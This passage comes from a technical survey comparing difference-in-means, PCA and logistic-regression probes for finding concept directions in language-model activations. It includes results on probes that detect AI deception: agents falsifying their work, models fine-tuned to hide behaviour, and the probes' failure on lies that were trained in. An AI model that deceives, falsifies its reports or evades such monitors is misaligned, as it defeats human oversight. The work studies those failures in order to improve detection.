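| All eight activations, no pairs | $\Sigma + \frac{1}{4}\delta\delta^\top$ | (0, 1) |
| Random unlabelled pairs | $2\Sigma + \frac{1}{2}\delta\delta^\top$ | (0, 1) |
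| Each positive with a random negative, signs flipped | $2\Sigma + \delta\delta^\top$ | (0.12, 0.99) |
| Matched pairs, signs flipped | $C + \delta\delta^\top$ | (0.89, 0.45) |

Only the matched pairs recover $\delta$. The other three inputs give the topic axis, or something within seven degrees of it.

So when random pairs work on real data, the concept must already be one of the largest sources of variation among the single activations. LAT's template may contribute to this. If every prompt ends with a question about how truthful an answer is, the activation at the last token probably depends a lot on truthfulness and less on whether the answer was about chemistry or football. But in that case, plain PCA on the same templated prompts should work about as well as random pairs.

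Class balance also matters. If a fraction $p$ of the pooled examples is positive, the weight of $\delta\delta^\top$ in $T$ is $p(1-p)$, which falls from 0.25 in balanced data to 0.09 when 10% of examples are positive. To give LAT equal numbers of positives and negatives, Beaglehole and colleagues repeated randomly chosen examples of the smaller class. With ten negatives and one positive, they would use the positive ten times. Every difference would then contain that example's topic and wording, and so would $\delta$.

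### Im and Li's objection

Im and Li argue that PCA is unsuitable for extracting a concept direction from paired differences, even in the simplest case, where every positive activation equals its negative partner plus the same vector $v^*$. The difference in means correctly returns $v^*$, but the paired differences are all identical, so they have no variance and their first principal component is undefined.

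This is correct if all the differences run from negative to positive. With LAT's sign flips, however, half the differences are $v^*$ and half are $-v^*$, so their covariance is $v^*v^{*\top}$ and the first component is the direction of $v^*$. The idealised case is therefore an objection to centred PCA without sign flips, which is how Im and Li define the method, but not to Zou and colleagues' recipe.

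They are still right that the direction of highest variance needn't be the direction of the concept, and the second row of the table, with $\delta = (2, 0)$, is a case where flipping doesn't help. When they projected real activations for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) onto the PCA direction, positives and negatives did not separate along it, and the activations varied mainly in a nearly perpendicular direction. Deleting $\delta$ could also produce this result, so the result alone doesn't show which of the two problems they ran into.

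The first component could also reflect the format of their data, which consists of multiple-choice prompts that end in A or B, as in the work of Panickssery and colleagues. Let $L$ be the effect of the letter on the activation, A minus B. If the positive answer is A, the paired difference is roughly $\delta + L$, and if it is B, the difference is roughly $\delta - L$. Balancing the letters removes $L$ from the average, but in PCA it still contributes $LL^\top$ to $C$, with or without sign flips. If the letter affects the activation more strongly than the behaviour does, the first component will be close to the letter direction. This seems quite likely, given how clearly the letter showed up in the plots of Panickssery and colleagues.

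Im and Li also tested PCA on the single activations. When they added the resulting vectors to the model, the scores were within half a percentage point of those for PCA on differences, for all seven behaviours. The scores could be this close because both methods found the letter, or because neither vector had much effect. The vectors may have been too short to have much effect, since Im and Li scaled the PCA vectors to length one and multiplied them by at most 3, while the difference in means kept its natural length, which can be much greater. Rerunning the comparison with flipped signs and vectors of equal length would tell these explanations apart.

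### How much of the mean survives centring

Centring removes $\delta\delta^\top$ from the matrix, but the remaining components need not be perpendicular to $\delta$. Some pairs express a concept more strongly than others. If the paired differences are $t_i\delta$ with varying strengths $t_i$, they vary along $\delta$, and centred PCA will recover that direction.

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *HeadEdit*, measured how much of the mean difference these components recover. Their method changes a model's behaviour by editing the last activation before the model converts it into token scores. They run the model on a desirable and an undesirable completion of the same prompt, subtract the activations, centre the differences, and keep the first few principal components. They centre to reduce the influence of the mean difference, which contains everything that consistently separates the two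 kinds of completion, including format and tone.

For a task about when to call an external tool, they computed the share of the mean's squared length that lies within the space spanned by the first $r$ components:

$$q(r) = \frac{|V_r^\top \delta|^2}{|\delta|^2},$$

where the columns of $V_r$ are the components.

| Model | First 4 components | First 8 components |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-4B-IT | 67.0% | 79.6% |
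| Qwen3-4B | 51.1% | 62.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 37.4% | 43.0% |

Eight random directions would capture about 0.3% of the mean direction in models of this size, so the centred components overlap heavily with it in all three models, though they also miss much of it. The percentages are squared cosines, so Llama's 43.0% puts the mean direction 49 degrees away from the eight-dimensional space. The first component alone, which is all that LAT keeps, captures no more than the first four do together. Its cosine with the mean is at most 0.82 for Gemma, 0.71 for Qwen and 0.61 for Llama, and it could be far lower.

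He and colleagues then tried a version that reserves one of the components for the mean. In Llama, with the total number of components unchanged, this raised the accuracy of the model's decisions about tool use from 64.2% to 65.7% with four components and from 65.6% to 66.8% with eight. These small gains suggest that centring had removed useful information. They tentatively suggest that Llama's switch into tool-calling mode is the same whatever the tool, so it ends up in the mean, while the centred components reflect which tool the model calls and with what arguments. The models also write their tool calls in different formats, which may account for part of the difference between them.

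The data cover one task and three small models, so the percentages may not hold for other concepts. They do show that the damage from centring depends on the model, and a few lines of code can measure it whenever labels are available. The method that He and colleagues test under the name RePE also centres the paired differences before taking the first component. Like Im and Li's version, it differs from LAT with sign flips, so a poor score for it is weak evidence about LAT.

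### When an unsupervised method is worth having

If we have matched pairs and trust the labels, there isn't much reason to use PCA to find a single direction. The difference in means has a sign and a length, and it isn't tilted toward directions in which the differences vary a lot, as the first principal component can be. Randomly flipping the signs of the differences before running PCA discards the label information, which PCA may not recover.

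It often can. Suppose the variation between pairs is equally strong in all $d$ directions. A standard result on large random matrices then puts the squared cosine between the first component and the true $\delta$ at about

$$\frac{1 - c^2/(nd)}{1 + c/n},$$

provided that $c^2 < nd$. For the difference in means, the previous section gave $1/(1 + c/n)$. The price of not knowing the signs is therefore the factor $1 - c^2/(nd)$. Even with $c = 49$, as in Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 coordinates, 128 pairs would make this factor about 0.99. So a lack of labels costs almost nothing when the noise has no preferred direction. Real activations do have preferred directions, and a single strong nuisance feature can do far more harm than the missing labels.

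PCA is more attractive when the labels are unreliable. Swapping the two labels in a pair turns $d_i$ into $-d_i$, which leaves $d_id_i^\top$ unchanged, so mislabelling has no effect on the uncentred matrix. It does shorten the difference in means, as the previous section showed. With 72% of labels inverted, as in Henry's pairs for exfiltration, the difference in means needs five or six times as many pairs to reach the same precision (ignoring its sign). PCA needs no extra pairs, but using the same labels to choose its sign would give the wrong one. A small set of carefully checked labels would be enough to correct the sign.

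The pairs may also have no labels. Zou and colleagues point out that using unlabelled texts avoids annotators' mistakes, which matters most if we hope to extract knowledge that people don't have. The yes-or-no pairs of Burns and colleagues suit this situation well. If we always subtract "No" from "Yes", centring removes the effect of the answer word and keeps truth, for the same reason that their own subtraction of means does. Centring therefore helps when the order of subtraction follows something irrelevant, but it is a mistake when the order follows the concept, because it then removes the concept itself.

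The sign step also provides an easy check on the result. In panda-guard's code, the sign depends on how often the positive member of a pair scores higher than the negative one. If that happens in 90% of pairs, the component is related to the concept, or at least to something that accompanies it. If it happens in about half, the component reflects some other feature, and reversing the vector won't fix it.

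## Logistic-regression probes

A logistic-regression probe is a linear classifier trained to distinguish positive activations from negative ones. Researchers use its weight vector as the concept direction. The probe gives less weight to directions in which activations vary most within each class, because variation unrelated to the concept makes the classes harder to separate. The difference in means ignores this variation, and PCA tilts towards the directions in which activations vary most.

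The probe gives each activation $h$ a probability of being positive,

$$p(h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

where $w$ holds one weight per coordinate and $b$ is a constant called the intercept. With labels $y_i = 1$ for positives and $y_i = 0$ for negatives, and $N$ examples in total, training minimises

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big[y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i)\log(1 - p_i)\big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}|w|^2.$$

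The first part of the training objective is the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the probe is confident and wrong. The second part is the regularisation penalty, which keeps the weights small. This penalty usually doesn't apply to the intercept.

At the minimum the gradient is zero, which gives

$$\lambda w = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (y_i - p_i)\,h_i.$$

With a penalty, the weight vector is a weighted sum of the training activations, each counted in proportion to the probe's error on it. Misclassified examples have errors between one half and one, so they count most. Examples on the boundary have an error of one half, and those the probe classifies correctly and confidently count very little. In the difference in means, every example of a class counts equally.

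### The ideal weights for Gaussian classes

Suppose that positives and negatives follow Gaussian distributions with means $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ and the same covariance $\Sigma$. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that $h$ is positive are

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}(h - \mu_+)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu_+) + \tfrac{1}{2}(h - \mu_-)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu_-) + \text{constant}.$$

The terms quadratic in $h$ cancel because the covariances are equal. What remains is $\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}h$ plus a constant. This is linear in $h$, as the probe assumes, so with unlimited data and no penalty logistic regression finds

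$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta.$$

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936, gives the same direction. It chooses the $w$ that maximises $(w^\top\delta)^2 / (w^\top\Sigma w)$, the squared gap between the class means relative to the variance within the classes. If $\delta_j$ is the component of $\delta$ along an eigenvector of $\Sigma$ with variance $\gamma_j$, the corresponding component of $w$ is $\delta_j/\gamma_j$. The probe is therefore the difference in means with its high-variance components scaled down.

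In the four-pair example, $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ is proportional to $(12.5, 1.5)$ and lies 7 degrees from the first axis, compared with 27 degrees for $\delta$. The class means are 3.1 within-class standard deviations apart along $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, compared with 2.0 along $\delta$.

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) uses both directions in a method it calls mass-mean probing. The method takes $\delta$ as the candidate direction for truth. To classify statements from the dataset that supplied $\delta$, it uses the corrected score $\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}h$, which is LDA. One can also view the correction as a change of coordinates. Multiplying every activation by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ gives each direction a within-class variance of one, and the corrected score is the projection onto the difference in means in these new coordinates.

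The correction needs enough data to estimate $\Sigma$. For example, one dataset has 1,980 statements comparing numbers, while activations in LLaMA-2-13B have 5,120 coordinates. With fewer statements than coordinates, the sample covariance has no inverse, because the sample has no within-class variance in many directions. Dividing by that variance would give those directions unlimited weight. In practice, researchers add a small multiple of the identity matrix to $\Sigma$, or use a pseudo-inverse, which leaves those directions out.

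### A nuisance feature that overlaps with the concept

Marks and Tegmark use a hypothetical case with two features to argue that logistic regression can miss a concept's direction even when the data contain no confound. Suppose the concept lies along $(1, 0)$ and a nuisance feature lies along $(0.6, 0.8)$, and let

$$h = y\,(1, 0) + s\,(0.6, 0.8) + \text{noise}.$$

Here $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the concept. The strength of the nuisance feature, $s$, is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 3, and the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each coordinate. All three are independent.

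The nuisance feature cancels from the difference in means, $\delta = (2, 0)$, which points exactly along the concept's direction. But projecting onto $(1, 0)$ measures the concept poorly, because the result is $y + 0.6s$ plus noise, and the nuisance term is usually larger than the concept term. A threshold halfway between the class means classifies 71% of examples correctly.

Now project onto $(0.8, -0.6)$, which is perpendicular to the nuisance. The score is

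$$0.8y + s(0.48 - 0.48) = 0.8y$$

plus noise. The signal has shrunk by a fifth, but the nuisance has vanished and accuracy rises to 99.6%. For example, with $y = 1$ and $s = -4$ the activation is $(-1.4, -3.2)$ before noise. Its first coordinate suggests that the concept is absent, while its score along $(0.8, -0.6)$ is 0.8, as it should be.

The exact direction $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ is 36.4 degrees from the concept direction. As the variance of the nuisance grows, the probe tends to $(0.8, -0.6)$, which is 36.9 degrees away. The probe puts a large negative weight on the second coordinate even though the concept doesn't affect it. It uses the second coordinate to estimate the nuisance and subtract it from the first.

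The tilt depends on the overlap between the features. If the nuisance lay along $(0, 1)$, perpendicular to the concept, the probe would point along $(1, 0)$ however strong the nuisance was. In general, $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ has the same direction as $\delta$ exactly when $\delta$ is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter condition, that the covariance must be the same in every direction, but this is necessary only if the two directions must agree for every possible concept.

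The gain in accuracy also depends on the nuisance feature keeping the same direction in new texts. Suppose new texts contain a different nuisance feature of the same strength, along $(0.6, -0.8)$. The score along $(0.8, -0.6)$ becomes $0.8y + 0.96s$, and accuracy drops to 61%, while projecting onto $(1, 0)$ still gives 71%. This is a good reason to drop the covariance correction and project onto $\delta$ itself when testing on a new dataset, as Marks and Tegmark did.

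### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists had the same problem when they trained classifiers on brain recordings and took large weights as a sign of where the brain processes something. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) distinguish filters from patterns. A filter extracts a signal from the data through its dot product with a measurement. A pattern describes how the signal shows up in the measurements, and multiplying it by the signal's strength gives the signal's contribution to the data. A probe's weight vector is a filter, and the difference in means is a pattern.

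Their simplest example has two recording channels. The first picks up the signal of interest plus a heartbeat, and the second picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal, so the ideal filter is $(1, -1)$, with equally large weights on both channels. The pattern is $(1, 0)$, because only the first channel contains the signal. A surgeon who used the filter to locate a brain function could cut in the wrong place.

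To turn a filter into a pattern, one multiplies it by the covariance of the data:

$$a = \frac{T w}{w^\top T w},$$

where $T$ is the covariance of all the activations, as in the previous section. The $j$-th entry of $Tw$ is the covariance between coordinate $j$ and the filter's output, so the pattern shows which coordinates rise and fall with the score. The denominator, the variance of the score, only sets the length.

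A second example from Haufe and colleagues shows the conversion in numbers. The class means are $(1.5, 0)$ and $(-1.5, 0)$, and the within-class covariance is

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1.02 & -0.30 \\ -0.30 & 0.15 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The LDA filter is proportional to $(1, 2)$, so it puts twice as much weight on the second channel, which has no information about the class. Multiplying by $\Sigma$ gives $(1.02 - 0.60,\ -0.30 + 0.30) = (0.42, 0)$, which correctly gives the second channel a value of zero. Even so, the filter's output has a correlation of 0.92 with the class label, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone.

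$T$ and $\Sigma$ give the same pattern here, up to scale. For balanced classes, $T = \Sigma + \frac{1}{4}\delta\delta^\top$, so multiplying $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ by either matrix gives a multiple of $\delta$. The pattern for an ideal probe is therefore the difference in means, which we can compute without training a probe. If a probe has learned something else, such as text length, the formula returns the pattern for that instead.

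In real language models, a probe's weights and its pattern can point in very different directions. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, trained 150 probes on activations from LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B while the models reasoned step by step. They labelled an activation positive if copying it into a second run, in which the model had to answer at once, led to the correct answer. The median cosine between a probe's weights and its pattern was 0.30 for LLaMA and 0.23 for Qwen (angles of about 73 and 77 degrees). The median cosine between the pattern and the difference in means was 0.99, but the algebra above nearly guarantees this, so it isn't independent evidence that $\delta$ is the right direction. The low cosines do show that the covariance correction makes a large difference in these models. By Belrose's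 argument, the angle would exceed 90 degrees only for a probe that did no better than a constant guess on its training data.

*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) compared both vectors with a known concept direction in image classifiers. The researchers added artificial concepts to images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, so that they had each image with and without the concept. At every layer they tested, the pattern was closer to the true direction than the weights of a linear classifier were, while the classifier separated the two groups of images better. But they defined the true direction as the change in activation when the concept is added to an image. The difference in means is an average of such changes, so the pattern was almost certain to be closer. The experiment confirms that a pattern describes how activations change with a concept,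 but it does not show how much moving activations along either vector changes the output.

### More dimensions than examples

The formula $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ assumes far more examples than coordinates. Interpretability datasets often have a few hundred pairs, while an activation in LLaMA 3.1 8B has 4,096 coordinates. If the activations are linearly independent, we can choose a weight vector that gives each training example any score we like. A probe can therefore separate the training data perfectly even if we assign the labels at random, so only its accuracy on new examples is informative.

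There are also infinitely many perfect separators, because adding to $w$ any vector perpendicular to all the training activations leaves every training score unchanged. Without a penalty, the loss has no minimum, since doubling the length of a perfect separator always lowers the loss. The probe's final direction then depends on the training procedure.

Gradient descent usually starts from $w = 0$ and $b = 0$, where every predicted probability is one half. For balanced classes, the first step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

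$$w = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i \big(y_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)h_i = \frac{\eta}{4}\,\delta.$$

After one step, the probe points exactly along the difference in means. This also holds for classes of different sizes if one first subtracts the overall mean from the activations.

The later steps rotate the probe toward the maximum-margin separator, which keeps the nearest examples as far as possible from the boundary. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the direction of $w$ converges to this separator. Once the probe classifies everything correctly, each example's pull on $w$ shrinks exponentially with its score, so eventually only the examples closest to the boundary affect its direction.

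In the four-pair example, the maximum-margin separator points along $(7, 1)$, which is 8 degrees from the first axis. It depends on only three of the eight activations, $(2, 3)$, $(1, 8)$ and $(2, 1)$. Moving any of the other five slightly would change $\delta$ but not the separator.

Convergence is very slow. For almost all datasets, the distance to the limiting direction shrinks like $1/\log t$ after $t$ steps, while the loss shrinks like $1/t$. Halving the distance therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. A probe trained without a penalty may have a tiny loss and still be some distance from the limiting direction, so two researchers who stop after different numbers of steps can get different directions from the same data.

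Soudry and colleagues' proof covers plain gradient descent, and they note that adaptive optimisers such as Adam can lead to a different separator. The proof also assumes a probe with no intercept. Adding an intercept by appending a constant coordinate to each activation vector changes the limit slightly, because the intercept's size then counts towards the length of the weight vector.

The maximum-margin separator points almost exactly along $\delta$ when the noise is equally strong in all directions and there are far more dimensions than examples. The noise vectors of different examples are then nearly perpendicular and about equally long, so every example is about equally close to the boundary. The separator moves away from $\delta$ when a few nuisance directions are much stronger than the rest.

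### Regularisation and scaling

A penalty gives the loss a unique minimum, and its strength $\lambda$ determines where the probe lies between two extremes. When $\lambda$ is very large, the weights are tiny and every probability is close to one half, so for balanced classes $w \approx \delta/(4\lambda)$ and the probe points along the difference in means, $\delta$. As $\lambda$ goes to zero on separable data, the probe approaches the maximum-margin separator.

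For Gaussian classes with equal covariance, we can follow the whole path. The average of $(y - p)h$ then works out to $A\delta - B\Sigma w$, where $A$ and $B$ are positive numbers that depend on $w$. Setting this equal to $\lambda w$ gives

$$w \propto (\Sigma + \rho I)^{-1}\delta, \qquad \rho = \lambda/B.$$

With no penalty, $\rho$ is zero and we get the LDA direction. As the penalty grows, $\rho$ comes to outweigh the variances in $\Sigma$, and $w$ turns towards $\delta$. For the two-feature example the path looks like this:

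| $\rho$ | Direction of the probe | Angle from the concept | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (0.80, −0.59) | 36° | 99.6% |
| 1 | (0.85, −0.53) | 32° | 98.6% |
| 10 | (0.96, −0.26) | 15° | 80% |
| 100 | (1.00, −0.04) | 2° | 72% |
| Infinite | (1, 0) | 0° | 71% |

Researchers usually choose the penalty that gives the best results on held-out examples. Mehrafarin and Konstas, for example, tried eight penalty strengths from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{3}$ and kept the one with the highest AUC. In the table, using no penalty gives the best held-out results but also the direction furthest from the concept.

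PCA belongs on the same path, on the far side of $\delta$. Fel and colleagues connect filters and patterns through a statistical method called continuum regression, which in one form chooses the unit vector $v$ that maximises

$$(v^\top\delta)^2\,(v^\top T v)^{\gamma - 1}.$$

At $\gamma = 0$ this is equivalent to Fisher's criterion, and the solution is the LDA direction. At $\gamma = 1$ the variance drops out and the solution is $\delta$. As $\gamma$ increases further, variance gets more weight and $v$ approaches the first principal component of the activations. Between 0 and 1 the solutions have the form $(T + \rho I)^{-1}\delta$, the path of the regularised probe. Beyond 1 they have the form $(\kappa I - T)^{-1}\delta$, where $\kappa$ is larger than every eigenvalue of $T$. The same form, with $C$ in place of $T$, appeared in the previous section for PCA with flipped signs. All three methods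 start from the same $\delta$ but differ in whether they discount, ignore or favour variance.

The angle between a probe and a concept also depends on the units of the coordinates, so it means little unless we know them. If we multiply the first coordinate of the two-feature example by ten, the concept still lies along $(1, 0)$, but the vector that gives the same scores as $(0.8, -0.6)$ is now $(0.08, -0.6)$, which is 82 degrees from the concept. Pahde and colleagues found the same effect in a toy experiment that enlarged one axis a thousandfold.

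Many researchers standardise the activations first, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. Without a penalty, and with enough data that no perfect separator exists, this changes nothing once one converts the weights back to the original units. With a penalty it does. If $D$ is the diagonal matrix of the coordinates' variances, the converted weights in the Gaussian case are proportional to

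$$(\Sigma + \rho D)^{-1}\delta.$$

With standardisation, a heavy penalty leads to $D^{-1}\delta$ instead of $\delta$, so even a strongly regularised probe gives less weight to noisy coordinates. In the four-pair example, a heavy penalty gives a direction 27 degrees from the first axis without standardisation and 7 degrees with it. The 7-degree angle equals the LDA angle because the two coordinates happen to be uncorrelated across all eight activations. Standardisation usually makes only part of the correction that $\Sigma^{-1}$ makes, because it ignores correlations between coordinates.

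The weights also vary more from sample to sample than the difference in means does. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and compared the two least similar versions. The median cosine was 0.82 for LLaMA and 0.84 for Qwen, against 0.99 for the difference in means. Any two versions shared three quarters of their training questions, so probes trained on separate questions would probably be less similar.

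*Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) applies the stricter split-half check, splitting the data so that the halves share no topics. It converts the probes' weights back to the original units before comparing them. For English text read at the last token, the halves agreed more closely for the difference in means (0.858 in the model E2B and 0.877 in E4B) than for the probe (0.516 and 0.676). For Yoruba text in E2B, neither method found a stable direction, with agreement of 0.105 for the difference in means and −0.016 for the probe. The comparison used one fixed penalty, and a stronger one would probably have made the probes more stable by moving them towards the difference in means.

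## How the three methods compare as detectors

A direction is a good detector if its scores separate positives from negatives in new texts. Accuracy depends on where we set the threshold, but AUC doesn't, because it uses only the order of the scores. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level, and an AUC near zero means the detector separates the classes well but scores negatives above positives. Some studies report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on positives and negatives, so that a large class can't dominate the result.

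A high AUC doesn't guarantee a useful detector. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.979 for a probe that looks for falsification in the work of AI agents. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification. At 1% it caught only 18.9%. Thresholds are also easy to get wrong. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving found an error in the code that set the threshold for an earlier deception probe. After they corrected it, the share of deceptive responses caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from at least 96% to 73.2%.

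### Shortcuts that inflate scores

A forty-layer model offers forty directions per method, and some will do well on a given test set by luck, so researchers should choose the layer on separate data. In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) used directions for code correctness to pick a working program out of four candidates, where guessing would succeed 25% of the time. In one experiment, they computed the difference in means from correct programs and copies with a single inserted bug. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, this direction succeeded 36.8% of the time at the layer with the best test score, but only 19.6% of the time at the layer chosen on held-out pairs, which is worse than guessing.

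The same experiment shows that testing on data built like the training data can mislead. The direction scored 83.3% on new pairs of a program and its damaged copy because it captured a difference between the two, but that difference was no help in judging independently written programs.

Choosing a probe's sign using the test labels can turn an AUC of 0.2 into 0.8. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested a probe that its developers had made from a single question, "Are you being deceptive?", with the answers "Yes" and "No". The developers had chosen its sign from their own experiments. On three of the five new tests, its AUC was 0.196, 0.000 and 0.956. Choosing the sign separately for each test would have changed the first two to 0.804 and 1.000, making a badly unreliable probe look excellent.

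Random directions are a good baseline because even they score above 0.5 when the sign can be chosen. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) scored ten million random directions, using the training data to choose each sign, and found that reasonably good ones were fairly common.

Another baseline is to train on shuffled labels. If the resulting probe still beats chance, something is wrong with the test, such as an overlap between training and test examples. But shuffling can't reveal that a probe has learned a nuisance feature. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) checked for this more directly by inserting responses that stated no value, so there was nothing to lie about. Its probes still distinguished the honest instructions from the deceptive ones.

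### Logistic regression against the difference in means

Logistic regression usually detects concepts better than the other two methods on new examples that resemble the training data. Henry compared the methods on 17 concepts in each of six models, for 102 combinations. For each combination, he fitted every method on the same 200 pairs at the same layer and tested it on the same 50 held-out pairs. He kept both texts in a pair on the same side of the split so that a probe couldn't score well on a text just because it had trained on a near-copy.

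The mean AUC was 0.998 for logistic regression, 0.997 for LDA and 0.965 for the difference in means. Most of the gap came from the 22 combinations where the difference in means scored below 0.95, in which logistic regression added 0.119. In the 54 where the difference in means already reached 0.99, logistic regression added only 0.002. The low scores mostly involved deception, threat severity, causation and authorisation. Both methods used the same activations, so the activations contained the information needed for detection, but the difference in means gave too much weight to noisy directions.

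The advantage is much less reliable when the test data differ from the training data. Mallen and colleagues studied this by fine-tuning models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for example, a model given a "Bob" prompt should accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high. They fine-tuned eight models on each of twelve datasets, making 96 "quirky" models. They then trained detectors of the right answer on the easiest questions with "Alice" in the prompt and tested them on the hardest questions with "Bob", where the model's own output was often wrong.

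The reported score for each method is the fraction of an AUC gap it recovers. A score of zero corresponds to an AUC of 0.53, from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and a score of one corresponds to an AUC of 0.87, from a probe trained and tested on truthful contexts.

| Method | Activations | Share of gap recovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | End of the prompt | 0.68 |
| Difference in means | End of the prompt | 0.69 |
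| LDA | End of the prompt | 0.60 |
| Logistic regression | Both answers in a contrast pair | 0.75 |
| Difference in means | Both answers in a contrast pair | 0.72 |
| Paired-difference PCA | Both answers in a contrast pair | 0.54 |

At the end of the prompt, logistic regression and the difference in means are nearly tied on average. Logistic regression did better on all four text datasets with a usable gap (hemispheres, science questions, sentiment and textual inference), while the difference in means did better on all five arithmetic datasets. For inference, the shares were 0.83 for logistic regression and 0.65 for the difference in means, and for addition they were 0.74 and 0.87. With contrast pairs, this pattern held in eight of the nine datasets. The paper doesn't explain the pattern, so it is hard to predict which method would do better on a new task.

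Recent results on deception are just as mixed. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares logistic regression with the difference in means at the last token. Logistic regression had the higher AUC on data like the training set (0.996 against 0.948), but the difference in means had the higher AUC on two unlike datasets pooled together (0.696 against 0.571). A logistic-regression probe that used an average over tokens did best on the unlike data, at 0.722, so the choice of token mattered more there than the choice of method.

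In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained both methods on 1,000 examples from one deception dataset and tested them on four different kinds of lie. In Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, logistic regression averaged 0.47 and the difference in means 0.41. Neither is better than guessing, so the comparison gives little reason to prefer either method. When the model falsely denied having hazardous knowledge, both scored between 0.13 and 0.19, so they ranked lies as more honest than true answers. New probes trained on half of each test set, using activations from a follow-up question, averaged 0.93. The activations therefore carried information about these lies that the directions learned from other lies didn't capture.

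Lies that a model learns in training are harder to detect than lies it tells because of a prompt. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned 13 models to hide some behaviour and checked that the models' written reasoning acknowledged it. They tested two logistic-regression probes and a classifier that used only the model's output probabilities. The three detectors' median balanced accuracies fell from 0.81–0.85 on prompted lies to 0.50–0.65 on trained ones.

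### Paired-difference PCA

With clean, matched pairs, PCA and the difference in means usually give almost the same detector. Henry also fitted uncentred PCA to the paired differences, and the median cosine between its direction and the difference in means was above 0.99. PCA's AUC was lower by an average of 0.0071 (95% confidence interval 0.0033 to 0.0111) at the layer just after the concept takes shape, and by 0.0045 at the layer where the classes are furthest apart.

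Henry also reports that the gap grows as the directions diverge, from 0.003 where their cosine was at least 0.99 to 0.139 where it was below 0.90. These figures can't be quite right as stated, because together with the cases in between they average to about 0.028, several times the overall gap. Still, PCA's tilt away from $\delta$ would produce this pattern. The gap also stayed the same from 10 to 200 training pairs, which suggests that it comes from this tilt rather than a shortage of data.

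The gap was larger for code correctness. Ribeiro and colleagues tried many combinations of prompt, token position and model, and the difference in means was generally better than PCA on both of their benchmarks. For their other choices, no option was consistently best. On BigCodeBench, with a neutral prompt and activations averaged over the program, the difference in means picked a correct program 77.4% of the time in Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B, against 65.7% for PCA. On the simpler HumanEval benchmark, the two methods were often within a point of each other. Ribeiro and colleagues centred the paired differences before PCA, which removes $\delta$ unless about half of the differences have flipped signs. This may account for part of PCA's disadvantage.

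In the quirky models, PCA recovered 0.54 of the gap, well below both supervised methods on the same contrast pairs. PCA needs no labels, so it can also be fitted on data that includes Bob's questions. When Mallen and colleagues fitted it on all the data, it recovered only 0.36 of the gap, even though they used correct labels to choose the sign.

PCA was also sensitive to wording. In Mistral 7B, replacing a single prompt template with a mixture of at least ten reduced PCA's share from 0.59 to 0.06, while the difference in means at the end of the prompt stayed at 0.74. Ending every template with "Is the statement factually correct?" raised PCA's share to 0.64. This supports the idea that LAT's template helps by making truth a large source of variation at the last token.

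PCA isn't always the worse detector, though. Von Klinski and colleagues compared two honesty probes for Llama 3.3 70B, one using PCA and the other logistic regression. The two probes had nearly identical training data, consisting of true scientific statements after an instruction to be honest or dishonest. The researchers tested how well each probe ranked true answers above false ones, including false answers that the model gave while playing characters such as a conspiracy theorist.

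| Test | AUC, PCA | AUC, logistic regression |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True answers from the normal assistant, false ones from a character | 0.921 | 0.862 |
| Both answers placed after the character's prompt | 0.824 | 0.438 |
| Context makes the false answer more likely | 0.588 | 0.399 |
| Character privately believes the false answer | 1.000 | 0.747 |
| Only the false answer follows a formatting instruction | 0.069 | 0.170 |

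PCA did better than logistic regression on four of the five tests, possibly because logistic regression relied on weak but consistent traces of the training instructions. These traces have little variance and so get large weights. However, the researchers also chose the two probes' layers differently, and the instructions were worded slightly differently. Both probes ranked the answers backwards on the last test because of a problem with the training prompts, which changing the method would not fix.

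### A nonlinear feature learner

All of these methods fit a linear score. Beaglehole and colleagues tried a recursive feature machine, which first fits a nonlinear function that predicts the concept from the activations. It then computes the function's gradient at each training example and averages the outer products of these gradients into a matrix. It uses this matrix to redefine distances between activations, refits the function, and repeats. The top eigenvectors of the matrix are the directions along which the prediction changes most.

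The gains over linear methods were uneven. These are the accuracies for detecting hallucinations (made-up claims) with the best single layer of Llama-3.1-8B:

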